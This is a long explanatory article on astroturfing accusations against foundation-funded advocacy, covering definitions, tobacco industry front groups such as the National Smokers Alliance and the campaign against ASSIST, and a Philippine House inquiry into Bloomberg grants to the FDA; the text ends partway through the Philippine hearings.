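# Foundation-funded advocacy accused of astroturfing: tobacco, climate, public health and AI safety

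## What counts as astroturf, and what does not

Astroturfing is the practice of presenting a political campaign as spontaneous public support while hiding its real sponsor. The word plays on "grassroots", the American term for politics started by ordinary citizens. Companies have run some of the best-known examples. Philip Morris created the National Smokers' Alliance in the 1990s to look like a movement of disgruntled smokers, according to U of T Magazine's *Astroturfing*. But opponents have also accused campaigns for tobacco control, soda taxes, gun laws, climate policy and, more recently, AI safety (reducing the dangers of artificial intelligence) of astroturfing, because much of their money comes from philanthropists. These accusations are donor attacks, which are arguments against a campaign based on who pays for it rather than what it proposes. Some expose a real deception, while others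 allege deception even though anyone could look up the campaign's funding.

AtlanticOER's *Understanding Astroturfing* describes grassroots campaigns as small local groups that band together to press a government, usually with volunteer labor and small local donations. Grasstops advocacy works through well-connected people, such as local leaders and experts, rather than large numbers of citizens. A front group looks independent but was set up or is directed by a sponsor whose interest it conceals. Foundation-funded advocacy is campaigning that runs largely on philanthropic grants, whether or not it has many members and whether or not it is open about its funding.

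### The word and its uses

Popik, in *Astroturf (Astroturfing)*, traces the political sense of the word to the *Washington Post* of August 7, 1985. Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas, had received piles of cards and letters from opponents of certain insurance provisions. "A fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf," he said, and dismissed the letters as "generated mail". (AstroTurf, the artificial grass, was first used in the Astrodome, a stadium in Houston.)

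Later accounts sometimes link the remark to a different dispute. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) connects it with alcohol taxes but leaves open whether the story is accurate. Popik's clippings suggest that such accounts combine two episodes. In April 1986 the *National Journal* quoted Bentsen making the same joke about clip-out coupons, which the Distilled Spirits Council had placed in newspaper advertisements against higher liquor taxes. His office had received 190 of them, and the senders had altered a third to say they supported the increase.

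The term soon spread beyond industry mail. By 1990 someone was using it to dismiss letters, calls and telegrams urging the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, to stay neutral on abortion. The accusation is easy to make, and people sometimes make it without evidence. In 2017 a staffer for Mimi Walters, a California congresswoman, called people at an anti-Trump town hall meeting "paid activists". In the Orange County Register's *'Paid' activism claim by Rep. Mimi Walters staffer upsets Irvine town hall gatherers* (2017), the sociologist David Meyer said that politicians often use this label to discredit people they dislike, and that others had made the same false claim about conservative Tea Party protesters.

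### Walker's three marks

Edward Walker, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has studied the consultants who mobilize members of the public for paying clients. Walker (2012), in *Grass Roots Mobilization, by Corporate America*, estimated that this was a $1 billion-a-year industry and that 40 percent of Fortune 500 companies used it. Walker (2014), in *Grassroots for Hire*, finds that commentators call participation astroturf for one or more of three reasons:

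1. It is heavily incentivized: people take part for a reward, or because they fear the consequences of staying out.
2. It is fraudulent: people do not believe or understand what they are saying, or organizers attribute to them things they never said.
3. It is a masquerade: an elite campaign with a hidden sponsor poses as a mass movement.

Walker is reporting how people use the word, and he does not give the three marks equal weight. Incentives are the weakest sign of astroturfing because nearly all advocacy groups offer them, if only information, company or the sense of being a political player. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 that groups need incentives because people who will benefit from a cause whether or not they help have little reason to help. Incentives can still look bad. Walker cites a consumer rewards program that offered members five points for visiting an American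 Medical Association advocacy site and 50 for emailing Congress.

Fraud is far more serious. In 2009 an employee of a public affairs firm with an energy-industry client sent a Virginia congressman forged constituent letters opposing a climate bill, and a congressional subcommittee opened hearings. Walker also describes a rally under the name "Citizens for Access to the Arts", which a consultancy staged for a television network that Time Warner Cable had dropped. The recruiting advertisement offered $20 an hour and told participants not to discuss their pay with the press. The participants were real people, but their attendance was not evidence of their views because they were paid to be there.

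The masquerade is the hardest to judge, and most academic definitions center on it. The consultants Walker interviewed defended hidden sponsorship in two ways. They said that a campaign is legitimate if its participants believe in the cause, and that federal law does not require advocacy organizations to disclose their donors, so critics could bring the same charge against those organizations. Walker accepts the second point. The first is incomplete, because a legislator who receives a thousand letters wants to know how many people cared enough to write unprompted, as well as whether they mean what they wrote. A hidden sponsor distorts that number even if every letter is sincere.

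This reasoning does not exempt charitable donors. Walker (2020), in *Astroturf Lobbying*, defines the practice as mobilizing mass participation for a usually covert patron, and he lists foundations and wealthy individuals as possible patrons, along with firms. The word "usually" allows for some patrons who act openly. In a 2015 op-ed, Walker discussed Uber's fight against a proposed cap on livery vehicles in New York. The company used its app to send customers to a petition, and the mayor and City Council received 17,000 emails. Walker said this was not grassroots politics, because the company had organized it from the top down. It was hardly astroturf in the strict sense either, since Uber's role was obvious to anyone who opened the app.

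### One budget, five campaigns

Suppose that a city council is considering a ban on gasoline-powered leaf blowers, and that supporters of the ban have $60,000 to spend. (The city and everyone in it are invented.)

In the first version, 1,200 households pay $50 each to a residents' association. The members elect a committee, and volunteers knock on doors. This is a grassroots campaign. In the second, the association has the same members but little money, and a foundation concerned with air quality gives it $60,000 to hire an organizer and print leaflets. The association names the foundation on its website. This is foundation-funded advocacy, though the public may see exactly the same campaign.

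In the third version, the foundation engages in grasstops advocacy instead, paying a consultant who persuades two pediatricians, a pastor and a retired fire chief to testify before the council. In the fourth, a manufacturer of battery-powered blowers spends the $60,000 on a new front group, Neighbors for Clean Air. The manufacturer writes the group's statements and keeps its own name off the letterhead. In the fifth, the manufacturer astroturfs without a front group by paying a consultant to fill the council chamber with hired residents, who say they came of their own accord.

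The categories can also combine. If the foundation in the third version asked the pediatricians to conceal its role and present themselves as part of a spontaneous local revolt, it would be astroturfing too, even with no commercial motive. Something close to this happened in a fight over tax returns. *The Industry Behind Turbotax's Astroturfing* (Walker, 2014), citing the news organization ProPublica, describes how Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, and allied industry groups used consultants to recruit NAACP officials and religious leaders to oppose a plan for the government to prepare simple returns. Walker explains that consultants look for such people because policymakers give less weight to lobbying by those with an obvious stake.

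### Four questions

Alloing and colleagues propose judging separately whether a campaign's citizens are authentic and whether its sponsors are open about their role. That separation is useful, but it misses ways money can shape an honest campaign with real members. Four questions cover more of these.

*Was the funder disclosed?* Disclosure comes in degrees. Working Families for Wal-Mart initially described the company as one of its funders, but Walker recounts that it was the only one. Voters are also more likely to see a funder's name on a leaflet than in a tax return that appears after the vote.

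One test is whether the funder gains financially from the policy. The regulation scholar Bruce Yandle described coalitions of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists want liquor stores closed on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers want the same law because it brings them customers, so the Baptists give the bootleggers cover. Walker adds that businesses often have to create their own moral supporters. A foundation normally claims to act on principle, as the Baptists do, but it or the person behind it may also profit from the policy. Financial gain does not make a policy wrong, but it gives the public a reason to want to know who the funder is.

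*Do the supporters exist and act independently?* A writer for a University of Illinois law journal observed that astroturf organizations often have large bank accounts and few members. Many legitimate organizations do too, and McNutt and Boland (2007) note in *Astroturf, Technology and the Future of Community Mobilization* that nonprofit advocacy has been moving from membership associations to professional organizations for years. Having few members therefore counts against a group mainly when it claims to have many. Real supporters may also be under pressure. For example, the American Petroleum Institute's 2009 rallies against climate legislation drew on employees of its member companies.

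Who decides a group's positions is the hardest thing to establish from outside. Agreement between a funder and a group proves little, because funders look for groups that already agree with them. Better evidence would be a grant agreement that dictates policy, a funder's employee in the group's meetings, or a change of position after the group receives the money. Leaked documents provided some such evidence in Australia. Tobacco Tactics reports that three tobacco companies gave about $5.4 million to the Alliance of Australian Retailers, which claimed to speak for corner stores, and that Chris Argent of Philip Morris had regular input into running it.

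Put to the leaf-blower campaigns, the questions give these answers:

| How the $60,000 is spent | Funder disclosed? | Funder gains financially? | Supporters real and independent? | Who decides positions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' dues | Yes | No | Yes | Elected committee |
| Foundation grant to the association | Yes | No | Yes | Committee, within the terms of the grant |
| Consultant recruits local leaders | Only if the speakers name the foundation | No | Real but few | Foundation and consultant, though speakers can refuse |
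| Neighbors for Clean Air | No | Yes | Few or none | Manufacturer |
| Hired crowd | No | Yes | Real people, hired to attend | Manufacturer |

### Three charges that need different evidence

Critics of foundation-funded campaigns often treat accusations of "astroturf", "elite capture" and "foreign interference" as if each supported the others. They are separate claims, and any one of them can be true of a campaign without the others being true.

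To call a campaign astroturf is to accuse it of deception. A critic has to show that the campaign posed as spontaneous while concealing its sponsor. Evidence that supporters were invented or hired makes the case stronger. Publishing the grants at the outset largely rebuts the charge.

Publishing the grants does not answer a charge of elite capture, which means control of a movement or public body by a few wealthy or powerful people. Here the evidence concerns power: what share of the budget one donor provides, whether the group could survive without him, whether it has ever defied him. Cody (2011), in *The Antidote to Astroturf*, called teachers' and parents' groups with Gates Foundation money astroturf because of the compromises they made to keep it. That is really a complaint about capture, and it would stand even if every group had printed the foundation's name on its banners. (Regulatory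 capture is different again. It means regulation shaped to serve the firms it is meant to govern, so the evidence for it lies in the rules themselves and in who benefits from them.)

An accusation of foreign interference adds a claim about nationality and purpose. Instructions, contracts or testimony are needed to show that a foreign government or interest directed the campaign, or that the campaign served that interest at the expense of the country where it took place. A bank record showing that money crossed a border is not enough. If it were, the charge would cover most international philanthropy, because an international foundation that openly pays for the same health policy in dozens of countries is foreign in nearly all of them.

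### Michael Bloomberg and the legal routes for money

Michael Bloomberg is a donor whose name recurs in disputes over tobacco, coal, soda, e-cigarettes and guns. He made his fortune from Bloomberg L.P., the financial data and news company that he co-founded and still largely owns. As mayor of New York City from 2002 to 2013, he banned smoking in bars and restaurants and tried unsuccessfully to limit the size of sugary drinks. He sought the Democratic nomination for president in 2020. Bloomberg Philanthropies covers his charitable giving, including his foundation, his company's philanthropy and his personal gifts. He also spends his own money on elections. "Bloomberg money" can therefore reach a campaign by several legal routes, some more visible to the public than others.

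Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code covers charities. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, and in return the charities must stay out of elections for public office and limit their lobbying. Advocacy on a ballot measure counts as lobbying, so a charity may do some of it. Private foundations fall under the same section, but a tax penalty effectively stops them from lobbying on legislation or earmarking grants for it. They may still give general support to charities that lobby. Walker points out that the tax code's definition of grassroots lobbying leaves out pressure on executive agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency.

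Charities file annual returns that anyone can read, but most are allowed to remove their donors' names from the public copy. Private foundations have to name their donors and list their grants. A foundation's return is therefore often a better source than the campaign's for finding out whether the foundation paid for the campaign.

Advocacy groups organized under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and do some electoral work, as long as elections are not their main activity. Gifts to them are not tax-deductible, and they generally do not have to name their donors publicly. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of the candidates. It must disclose its donors to the Federal Election Commission, which publishes the reports. Committees for state and local ballot measures follow state rules, which vary.

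These routes can combine. If a donor gives to a 501(c)(4) that then gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report may name only the 501(c)(4). This is dark money, political spending whose original donors the public cannot see. It overlaps with astroturf but is not the same thing. A 501(c)(4) that keeps its donors private but never claims a popular following is spending dark money, yet it may not deceive anyone about its support. A super PAC that calls itself Friends of Elm Street and reports a single billionaire donor has complied with federal disclosure law, but voters who see only its name on a flyer may still think it is a group of neighbors.

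## The tobacco industry's front groups in the United States

Lawsuits forced American tobacco companies to release their own memos, budgets and strategy papers, which show how the companies built front groups. People who suspect that a group is a front usually have to rely on less direct evidence, such as grants, job histories and shared slogans. The tobacco documents also cover the industry's attacks on health campaigns that received government or foundation money, which it sometimes accused of using front groups themselves.

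### How the documents became public

In the 1990s, state attorneys general sued tobacco companies to recover what Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, had spent on smoking-related illness. These and other lawsuits made the companies hand over internal documents. In 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with Philip Morris and the three other major tobacco companies, which had to pay $206 billion over 25 years, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. The companies also had to keep their documents on public websites for ten years. The University of California, San Francisco, keeps a permanent archive of them.

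The Justice Department brought its own case, *United States v. Philip Morris*, in 1999. It sued under the RICO Act, a law intended for organized crime, as Schillo, Boonn and colleagues (2021) explain in *Educating the public and lawmakers about tobacco industry interference*. In 2006 a federal court ruled, based on the internal documents, that Altria (Philip Morris's parent company), R.J. Reynolds and others had repeatedly broken that law. Rotman, Ballweg and Gray (2022), in *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts*, note that the court identified 145 acts of racketeering in its 1,682-page ruling. The companies appealed for 11 years before they began publishing the corrective statements the court had ordered.

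The archive is hard to search. For *Tobacco Industry Challenge to ASSIST*, White, Bero and colleagues searched it for papers about ASSIST, a federal antismoking program. They got more than 21,000 results, many of which merely contained the verb "assist". They reviewed about 1,350 documents and analyzed 166. Industry staff sometimes put an "x" or two before people's names to keep them confidential, and the indexing was so uneven that the researchers could not tell whether they had found every important paper. Because a memo may describe a plan that nobody carried out, the files are also better evidence of what executives intended than of what their plans achieved.

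### The National Smokers Alliance

White and colleagues quote a Philip Morris planning paper from July 1992, which said that efforts to enlist smokers directly against antismoking groups had been "generally unsuccessful". The paper also warned that there would be fewer potential activists as the number of smokers shrank.

Paying openly for a smokers' movement was awkward. In 1990 Brennan Dawson of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organization, told a reporter that if the institute funded smokers' rights groups, people might view them "as an arm of the tobacco industry". The remark appears in SourceWatch's *National Smokers Alliance*, which reprints a 1994 article by John Stauber, a critic of the public relations business. (SourceWatch has an interest of its own to declare. The American Legacy Foundation, an antismoking charity, paid for its tobacco pages from 2006 to 2009.)

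Philip Morris paid Burson-Marsteller, a public relations firm, to run the National Smokers Alliance. SourceWatch dates its founding to around 1990 or 1991, but *Consent and counter-mobilization* (2007), a history of the group, gives 1993 and says that it operated nationally from 1994 to 1999. A May 1994 *National Journal* article supports the later date. It reported that Burson-Marsteller's grassroots lobbying unit had started building the membership in 1993 and that the Alliance increasingly looked like a subsidiary of the firm. Thomas Humber, the Alliance's president and chief executive, was a Burson-Marsteller vice president.

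The firm recruited members through full-page newspaper advertisements with toll-free numbers. Callers received three free months of the Alliance's newsletter, ten cards for signing up other people, and stickers to leave in shops and restaurants, with a blank for writing how much they had spent there as smokers. A member who signed up ten others at $10 each could win a T-shirt. The Alliance also paid hundreds of young people, mostly unemployed college students, to find members in bars and bowling alleys. Its membership director said that 180 recruiters in Chicago had enlisted more than 40,000 people in two months and that the national total had passed 300,000, though the Alliance had an incentive to inflate these figures.

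The Alliance used its list of names and addresses to organize letters to officials. One mailing asked hundreds of thousands of smokers to write to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, to oppose a proposed rule on smoking at work. Members could also call a toll-free number to find out which officials to press that week.

The Alliance appeared to the public as a national association of smokers defending their rights. In a 1994 draft, a tobacco-related company described it as an alliance "of, by and for" the country's more than 50 million smokers, and said that it had worked with four other such companies to "facilitate the development" of the group in response to the anger of "our consumers". Stauber reported that the Alliance kept the names of its corporate funders and organizers off its materials. Journalists could find out about the sponsorship,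 as the *National Journal* did, but a smoker who signed a card in a bowling alley would not have learned about it from the card.

Philip Morris and its consultants also discussed using the Alliance for purposes that had little to do with why members had joined. SourceWatch's *Additional Items for Discussion* describes an outline of Burson-Marsteller's suggestions to the company. One was an advertising campaign to draw customers away from Taco Bell, a fast-food chain that had voluntarily gone smoke-free. Another was to ask members to help pay for Philip Morris's lawsuits. The outline does not prove that anyone acted on these ideas, but a firm would not normally suggest that an independent association's members help pay a company's legal bills.

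The Alliance also relied on corporate money. In July 1999, after Philip Morris withdrew its support, Humber wrote to Lorillard, another tobacco company, to ask for funds, according to SourceWatch's *W Thomas Humber*. The Alliance's national operations ended that year.

Many smokers disliked smoking bans, and plenty of the letters that Alliance members wrote were probably sincere. But the Alliance misrepresented how the letters came about, since a tobacco company had paid people to find the writers and tell them when to write. *Consent and counter-mobilization* concludes that, even with this paid organizing, the Alliance weakened regulations and taxes only in some campaigns.

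A petition drive in California was more plainly deceptive. Stauber reported that Philip Morris gave about half a million dollars to the Dolphin Group, a public relations firm whose chief executive set up Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions. Despite its name, the group was collecting signatures for a ballot measure that would have replaced hundreds of strict local smoking laws with a weaker state law. Some people signed because they wanted tougher rules. When a higher level of government bars a lower one from regulating something, as this measure would have done, it is called preemption.

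### What a list of grants would have missed

If Philip Morris had published every payment it made, readers would have known that it supported the Alliance, but not who wrote the group's plans or how carefully the company hid its part in other projects.

An email of May 1993 shows Philip Morris concealing its involvement. Josh Slavitt, who led much of the company's work against ASSIST, arranged for a colleague to send material on Colorado health groups to James Bennett, an academic critic of health charities. He told the colleague to avoid a Philip Morris return address or postal stamp, and added, "If there is a cover note, shred it."

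Other papers show companies supplying words their allies used in public. In March 1992, someone at R.J. Reynolds faxed a memo complaining that the government planned to fund antismoking lobbying. In August, Senators Malcolm Wallop, Orrin Hatch and Mitch McConnell sent the health secretary a letter with several passages almost identical to the memo's, including the same Minnesota example and closing argument. Company staff later drafted questions about ASSIST for a congressman to ask at a hearing, but White and colleagues found no evidence that he used them.

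The senators closed by arguing that government should not finance one side of a public debate. People can reasonably hold that view, and it is not wrong just because R.J. Reynolds wrote the argument. But a health secretary who knew the company had written it would have had a better idea of whose concern he or she was answering.

A Philip Morris briefing from December 1993 also makes the financial motive explicit. It told the company's marketing staff that antismoking groups wanted to "tax, restrict, and regulate the industry out of business", and described in detail the advertising, coupons and shop displays that local laws threatened. The company discussed freedom of choice and fairness to smokers too, and some executives may have believed in both, but in private they treated the local laws as a threat to sales.

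Companies could also get this kind of help from existing businesses and organizations. In November 1992 Kurt Malmgren of the Tobacco Institute complained that local officials kept hearing that only "the out-of-state tobacco industry" opposed their ordinances. He proposed that coordinators recruit local restaurant owners, shopkeepers and union leaders, persuade them to testify, and form "official local groups if necessary". *Hiding in the Shadows* describes a similar effort in Massachusetts, where Philip Morris used trade associations and other businesses to resist a rule on disclosing cigarette ingredients. The company polled the public to learn which industries would be most effective to involve. (*New image, same tactics* reports comparable lobbying through retailers over vaping in Australia.) Shopkeepers who sell cigarettes have a real stake in tobacco laws, but the companies misled people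 by making the opposition look more local and more widespread than it would have been without company help.

### The campaign against ASSIST

The American Stop Smoking Intervention Study (ASSIST) began in 1991. The National Cancer Institute, a federal agency, ran it with the American Cancer Society and funded health departments in 17 states (National Cancer Institute, 2020). The tobacco industry put the federal share at about $115 million over seven years. Much of the program went beyond helping individual smokers quit, with health departments building local coalitions to press for smoke-free air, higher tobacco prices, limits on advertising and tighter control of sales to minors.

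The tobacco companies saw the coalitions as the main threat. Susan Stuntz of the Tobacco Institute planned to tell its executive committee in 1992 that a network of campaigners "right down to the local level" had been a bigger problem for the industry in California than antismoking advertisements, and that ASSIST might reproduce that network in 17 more states. Malmgren recalled that on some days California had so many local hearings that the industry could not attend them all.

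The health secretary, Louis Sullivan, had announced ASSIST at a press conference, so opponents could hardly accuse it of having a secret sponsor. They accused it of illegal lobbying instead. According to Stuntz's speech, "catching the ASSIST coalitions in lobbying activities offers our best shot" at getting Congress or the states to redirect the money. White and colleagues also identified messages in the industry's papers about waste, greed among health professionals, cronyism and the use of front groups.

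The companies gathered their evidence with the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and with similar state laws. By early 1996, all 17 states had received requests from Fiscal Planning Services, a private company working for Philip Morris. Massachusetts hired a half-time lawyer to handle its requests, and staff in Washington State spent hundreds of hours on theirs. The companies had a legal right to the records, and taxpayers are entitled to know how a government program spends their money, but the industry also valued the disruption. Thomas Briant, a Minnesota lawyer who reported to the Tobacco Institute, wrote that ASSIST groups were contacting fewer cities than they had planned, perhaps because of the requests' "chilling effect".

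In 1992 the industry sent an observer, apparently from a Denver public relations firm, to a coalition meeting in Fort Collins, Colorado. The observer wore baggy clothes and carried a backpack to pass as a student. When someone at the meeting suggested sending a spy to a smokers' rights group, the observer waited for the subject to change and then left.

Whether ASSIST had broken the law depended on rules that changed during the program. At first, contractors could use federal money to lobby state and local lawmakers, but not Congress. Congress banned the use of federal funds to lobby state legislatures starting in October 1996. A stricter 1994 law, which the Tobacco Institute had helped to amend, also covered local councils, but it applied only to new contracts and so did not affect ASSIST until the program's final extension in October 1998. Opponents could therefore make a campaigner's lawful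 work sound improper by calling it "taxpayer-funded lobbying". Even an industry ally who was collecting documents for Philip Morris admitted that she did not know where education ended and lobbying began.

The accusations produced few findings of wrongdoing, though not none:

| Where | What opponents sought | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Five legal actions | In 1995 a judge found that the state health department had used public resources to support a tobacco tax initiative; ASSIST staff called the proven violations minor |
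| Minnesota | 16 ethics complaints about unregistered lobbying | The ethics board dismissed 15 because the groups had spent too little time and money on lobbying |
| Washington State | A complaint that ASSIST had misused public money | Regulators found minor reporting errors but no improper use of public funds for lobbying |
| Federal government | An inspector general's review of eight activities | Six were lawful, one was still under review in 1997, and one $1,470 advertisement should not have received federal money |

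The National Cancer Institute's auditors later decided that the advertisement had been a proper expense, but the institute itself ran the program. The institute also published the account of how the states experienced these disputes. That account comes largely from people who worked on ASSIST, and they called the Colorado violations "minor". A voter who opposed the tobacco tax could fairly have objected to a state agency spending public money to support it.

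Even so, the record does not support the industry's portrayal of the program as lawless, and some of the people promoting that portrayal knew their evidence was weak. In 1995 the owner of a small chain of Seattle tobacco shops filed the Washington complaint with help from Bob Kahn, a public relations consultant. Kahn sent the Tobacco Institute his proposed answers for a press conference to review. "My intent is to suggest abuse without actually claiming it," he wrote.

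The industry also tried to turn other health causes against the program. Philip Morris strategists hoped that campaigners on AIDS, prenatal care and child immunization would criticize the government for spending on tobacco control instead of their causes. *‘Public enemy no. 1’* describes the company's plan to send "emissaries" to AIDS organizations and tell them how much state money tobacco control received. The plan depended on the sincerity of these groups, which had urgent needs and might have made the argument without prompting.

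ASSIST's managers responded mainly by teaching people the rules. They issued legal guidance in 1993, updated it in 1997, and ran training sessions on what each kind of funding could pay for. Private partners such as the American Cancer Society could still lobby with their own funds, within the limits for charities. Some local groups still became so nervous that they gave up lawful work. Over time the states began to share what they knew about the requests and complaints, and Maine was ready when it faced them. In New York, campaigners accused Philip Morris of illegal lobbying over its own preemption effort, and won.

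It is unclear how much the attacks reduced ASSIST's effect. When an evaluation appeared that year, Myers (2003), president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, said that the program had reduced smoking, and he attributed the relatively small size of the reduction to the program's limited budget. The industry's resistance may also have limited the reduction, but White and colleagues do not claim to have shown this. By the end of 1995, 1,006 communities had adopted local tobacco controls, and 29 states had passed laws preempting such controls.

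### The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large private American health foundation, paid for some of the same work by supporting state antismoking coalitions through its SmokeLess States program. This overlapped with the National Cancer Institute's program, ASSIST, enough that the institute's evaluators had to allow for the effects of the foundation's state initiatives when they measured ASSIST.

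Industry consultants looked for ways to use the overlap. In January 1995 Ted Trimpa, a consultant to the Tobacco Institute, wrote a report on ASSIST in seven states. In Washington State, he singled out Robert Jaffe, a doctor who led the antismoking coalition there and had a role with the foundation. Trimpa reasoned that Jaffe was "probably" involved with a doctors' group that had received almost $200,000 from SmokeLess States and also held an ASSIST contract, so there might be "exploitable" self-dealing or misuse of funds. He added that Jaffe probably thought the ends justified the means, which might also offer political opportunities.

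Most of this was guesswork, but it raised a more reasonable concern. A later industry analysis reported that many of Washington's ASSIST contractors sat on the task forces that had recommended hiring them. If that was accurate, it was a conflict of interest, even though the industry reported it. Outsiders also have good reason to ask which money paid for lobbying when one coalition receives federal contracts, foundation grants and private donations. A coalition can answer that question by keeping separate accounts.

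None of this made SmokeLess States a front, since Trimpa could name the foundation, the program and the approximate size of the grant. He complained about how the recipients were connected.

Critics have also said that the foundation held shares in Johnson & Johnson and so stood to gain from the company's nicotine replacement products, which smokers use when they try to quit. Such a shareholding would be a financial interest, which a foundation should disclose whatever its motives. How much the holding explains about the foundation's grants would depend on its size, how much of the company's profit came from those products, and whether the grants favored them over measures such as cigarette taxes and smoke-free laws. A foundation that steered its grantees toward recommending a particular nicotine patch would deserve more criticism than one that owned the same shares but whose grantees campaigned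 for smoke-free restaurants.

### Where the evidence of funding runs out

A payment recorded in the tobacco archive does not by itself prove that the industry controlled the recipient, though it can look that way. *The Policy Dystopia Model*, a study of the industry's political methods, distinguishes recruiting existing groups from fabricating new ones. It also identifies more than 50 cases in which companies took up causes such as personal freedom or fair taxation to ally themselves with organizations that had no commercial connection to tobacco.

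The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was one such ally. *Should Employers Be Permitted not to Hire Smokers?* quotes a letter in which Lewis Maltby, an ACLU official, said that Philip Morris had given the organization $75,000 a year for three years, starting in 1988, for work on civil liberties in the workplace. He also said that his staff had worked closely with the company's public affairs department on particular bills. The two organizations did much more than share an opinion, and lawmakers who heard the ACLU's case for protecting smokers from job discrimination would have wanted to know that. But the ACLU existed long before the grant, and its reasons for opposing employers' control of workers' private lives apply to much besides smoking. Maltby's letter does not show that the ACLU's position changed when it received the money.

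In 1998 James Bennett and Thomas DiLorenzo published *CancerScam*, which attacked the American Cancer Society and called ASSIST "blatantly illegal tax-funded politics". Philip Morris had early drafts in its files, apparently from 1994, and proposed a $50,000 budget for publicity. It had also secretly sent Bennett research material. But White and colleagues found no document showing that anyone in the industry had recruited the two men to write the book, and both were already established critics of health charities.

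Inference is weaker still when it spans decades. If a critic found that tobacco companies had paid a free-market group in the 1990s, and that some of its staff and slogans later reappeared at rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, that would be good evidence that the companies had helped sustain an organization the movement drew on. It would be weaker evidence that tobacco money had helped create the movement, because such groups have other donors, their staff change jobs, and Americans were protesting against taxes long before Philip Morris became involved. The payments could not show why people attended a rally years later, or whether they would have come anyway.

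## The Philippine inquiry into Bloomberg tobacco-control grants

In 2021 a committee of the Philippine House of Representatives investigated the country's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for accepting $150,430 from an antismoking program funded by Michael Bloomberg. The FDA received the private money while it was working on rules for e-cigarettes and heated tobacco products, which warm tobacco instead of burning it. The dispute differed from the one over ASSIST in the United States, where opponents had complained that public money was reaching campaigners. Several Philippine lawmakers called the grant foreign interference, and one compared it to bribery. American free-market groups then cited the inquiry as evidence that Bloomberg was buying policy in poorer countries.

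### How Bloomberg money reaches a regulator

The Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use pays for antismoking work by governments and private groups in low- and middle-income countries, giving priority to those where smoking is most common. *Bloomberg's War Chest Probed* (Cross, 2020) dates it to 2006. Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns against tax increases and is hostile to Bloomberg, claims that his philanthropy has given the World Health Organization (WHO) more than $3 billion. Even if that is right, only part of the money was for tobacco control. In the Philippines, Representative Jericho Nograles told a hearing that several government agencies had received a total of $2.5 million since 2009, according to *PH groups note US think tank article on foreign 'meddling'*.

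The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American advocacy group, manages the grants program jointly with the International Union Against Tuberculosis and Lung Disease (The Union), a nonprofit based in Paris. Vital Strategies, a New York health organization affiliated with The Union, also signs grant agreements. Bloomberg also funds STOP, a tobacco industry watchdog in which The Union is a partner.

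According to a draft committee report of the Philippine House of Representatives (2021), the FDA sought its grant by writing terms of reference in 2016 and sending them to possible funders, including the WHO, the Asian Development Bank and The Union. Vital Strategies signed an agreement with the FDA that December, and a year later Vital Strategies handed management of the grant to The Union. The money went into the FDA's Special Regulatory Fund, which also holds the fees the agency collects from companies.

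The agreement limited spending to an agreed budget and work plan with specified targets. It also allowed the grantor's staff to examine documents and make spot checks. Foundations often set such terms to make sure grantees do the work they promised. But this grantee was a regulator, so the terms gave a private donor's agents some influence over how the regulator's staff spent their time.

The project ran from February 2017 to June 2020. Its stated goal was to help carry out four articles of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which the Philippines ratified in 2005. The articles cover the contents of tobacco products, what manufacturers must disclose about them, packaging, and advertising. The Philippine government expected to add $335,864, which would make the grant about 31 percent of the total. The FDA spent about 3.5 million pesos of the grant on temporary staff and most of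 the rest on laboratory supplies and a computer system. It returned 1.6 million pesos.

The whole grant was worth about 7.5 million pesos, a small sum for the FDA but a large one for the office that oversaw the project. Rolando Enrique Domingo, the FDA's director general, told the committee that the agency collected 500 to 600 million pesos a year in fees and received up to 200 million more from the national budget. But Ana Rivera, the FDA director who oversaw the project, said that her office had only 4 million pesos for operating expenses in 2016, as Villaruel (2021) reports in *Philippines*. Her office might not have been able to do the work without Bloomberg's money, though the FDA as a whole could easily have survived without it.

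### From the consultation to the vape bill

The FDA had a legal duty to write the rules. In January 2020 a new tax law, Republic Act 11467, gave it explicit authority over e-cigarettes and heated tobacco products and barred their sale to nonsmokers and to anyone under 21. The agency presented its draft guidelines at online consultations on October 6 and 8.

Congresswoman Estrellita Suansing asked there whether the FDA had received grants from foreign organizations. A technical officer said it had not, then said that a superior had given instructions not to answer the question, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Conflict of interest, unanswered questions prompt solons to suspend FDA vape* (2020). Suansing produced a record of the grant from Bloomberg's website, and a senior official admitted that the FDA had received it. House Deputy Speaker Deogracias Victor Savellano, who represented the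 tobacco-growing province of Ilocos Sur, asked the FDA to suspend the consultation and promised a congressional investigation. Within weeks, opponents of the guidelines were threatening to file graft charges, Cebu Daily News (2020) reported.

The FDA signed its final rules, Administrative Order 2020-0055, on December 1. Savellano and Suansing filed their resolution for an inquiry the next day. The committee on good government held hearings on March 16 and June 9, 2021.

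By then the House was also considering a bill to undo much of what the FDA had done by lowering the minimum age for buying vaping products from 21 to 18, allowing more flavors, and moving regulation from the FDA to the Department of Trade and Industry. The bill went to the full House for debate on the day of the first hearing, and the House passed it on May 25, two weeks before the second hearing. Ruffy Biazon, one of the few committee members who defended the FDA, told Villaruel (2022), in *The controversial legislative journey of the vape bill*, that he found the timing "curious" and had the impression that someone had orchestrated the attack. Suansing denied this, saying that the tobacco industry had not influenced her and that she only wanted to know whether donations could affect the agency's decisions.

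At the second hearing, Representative Sharon Garin, a deputy speaker, said that the donor had obviously meant to influence the FDA and that this was "tantamount to bribery". Rufus Rodriguez, another deputy speaker, suggested that officials had broken the anti-graft law, the code of conduct for public employees, and a 1979 law on foreign agents. He also asked whether Bloomberg's organizations had registered under that 1979 law, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Solons flag possible violations on FDA's receipt of money from foreign NGO* (2021).

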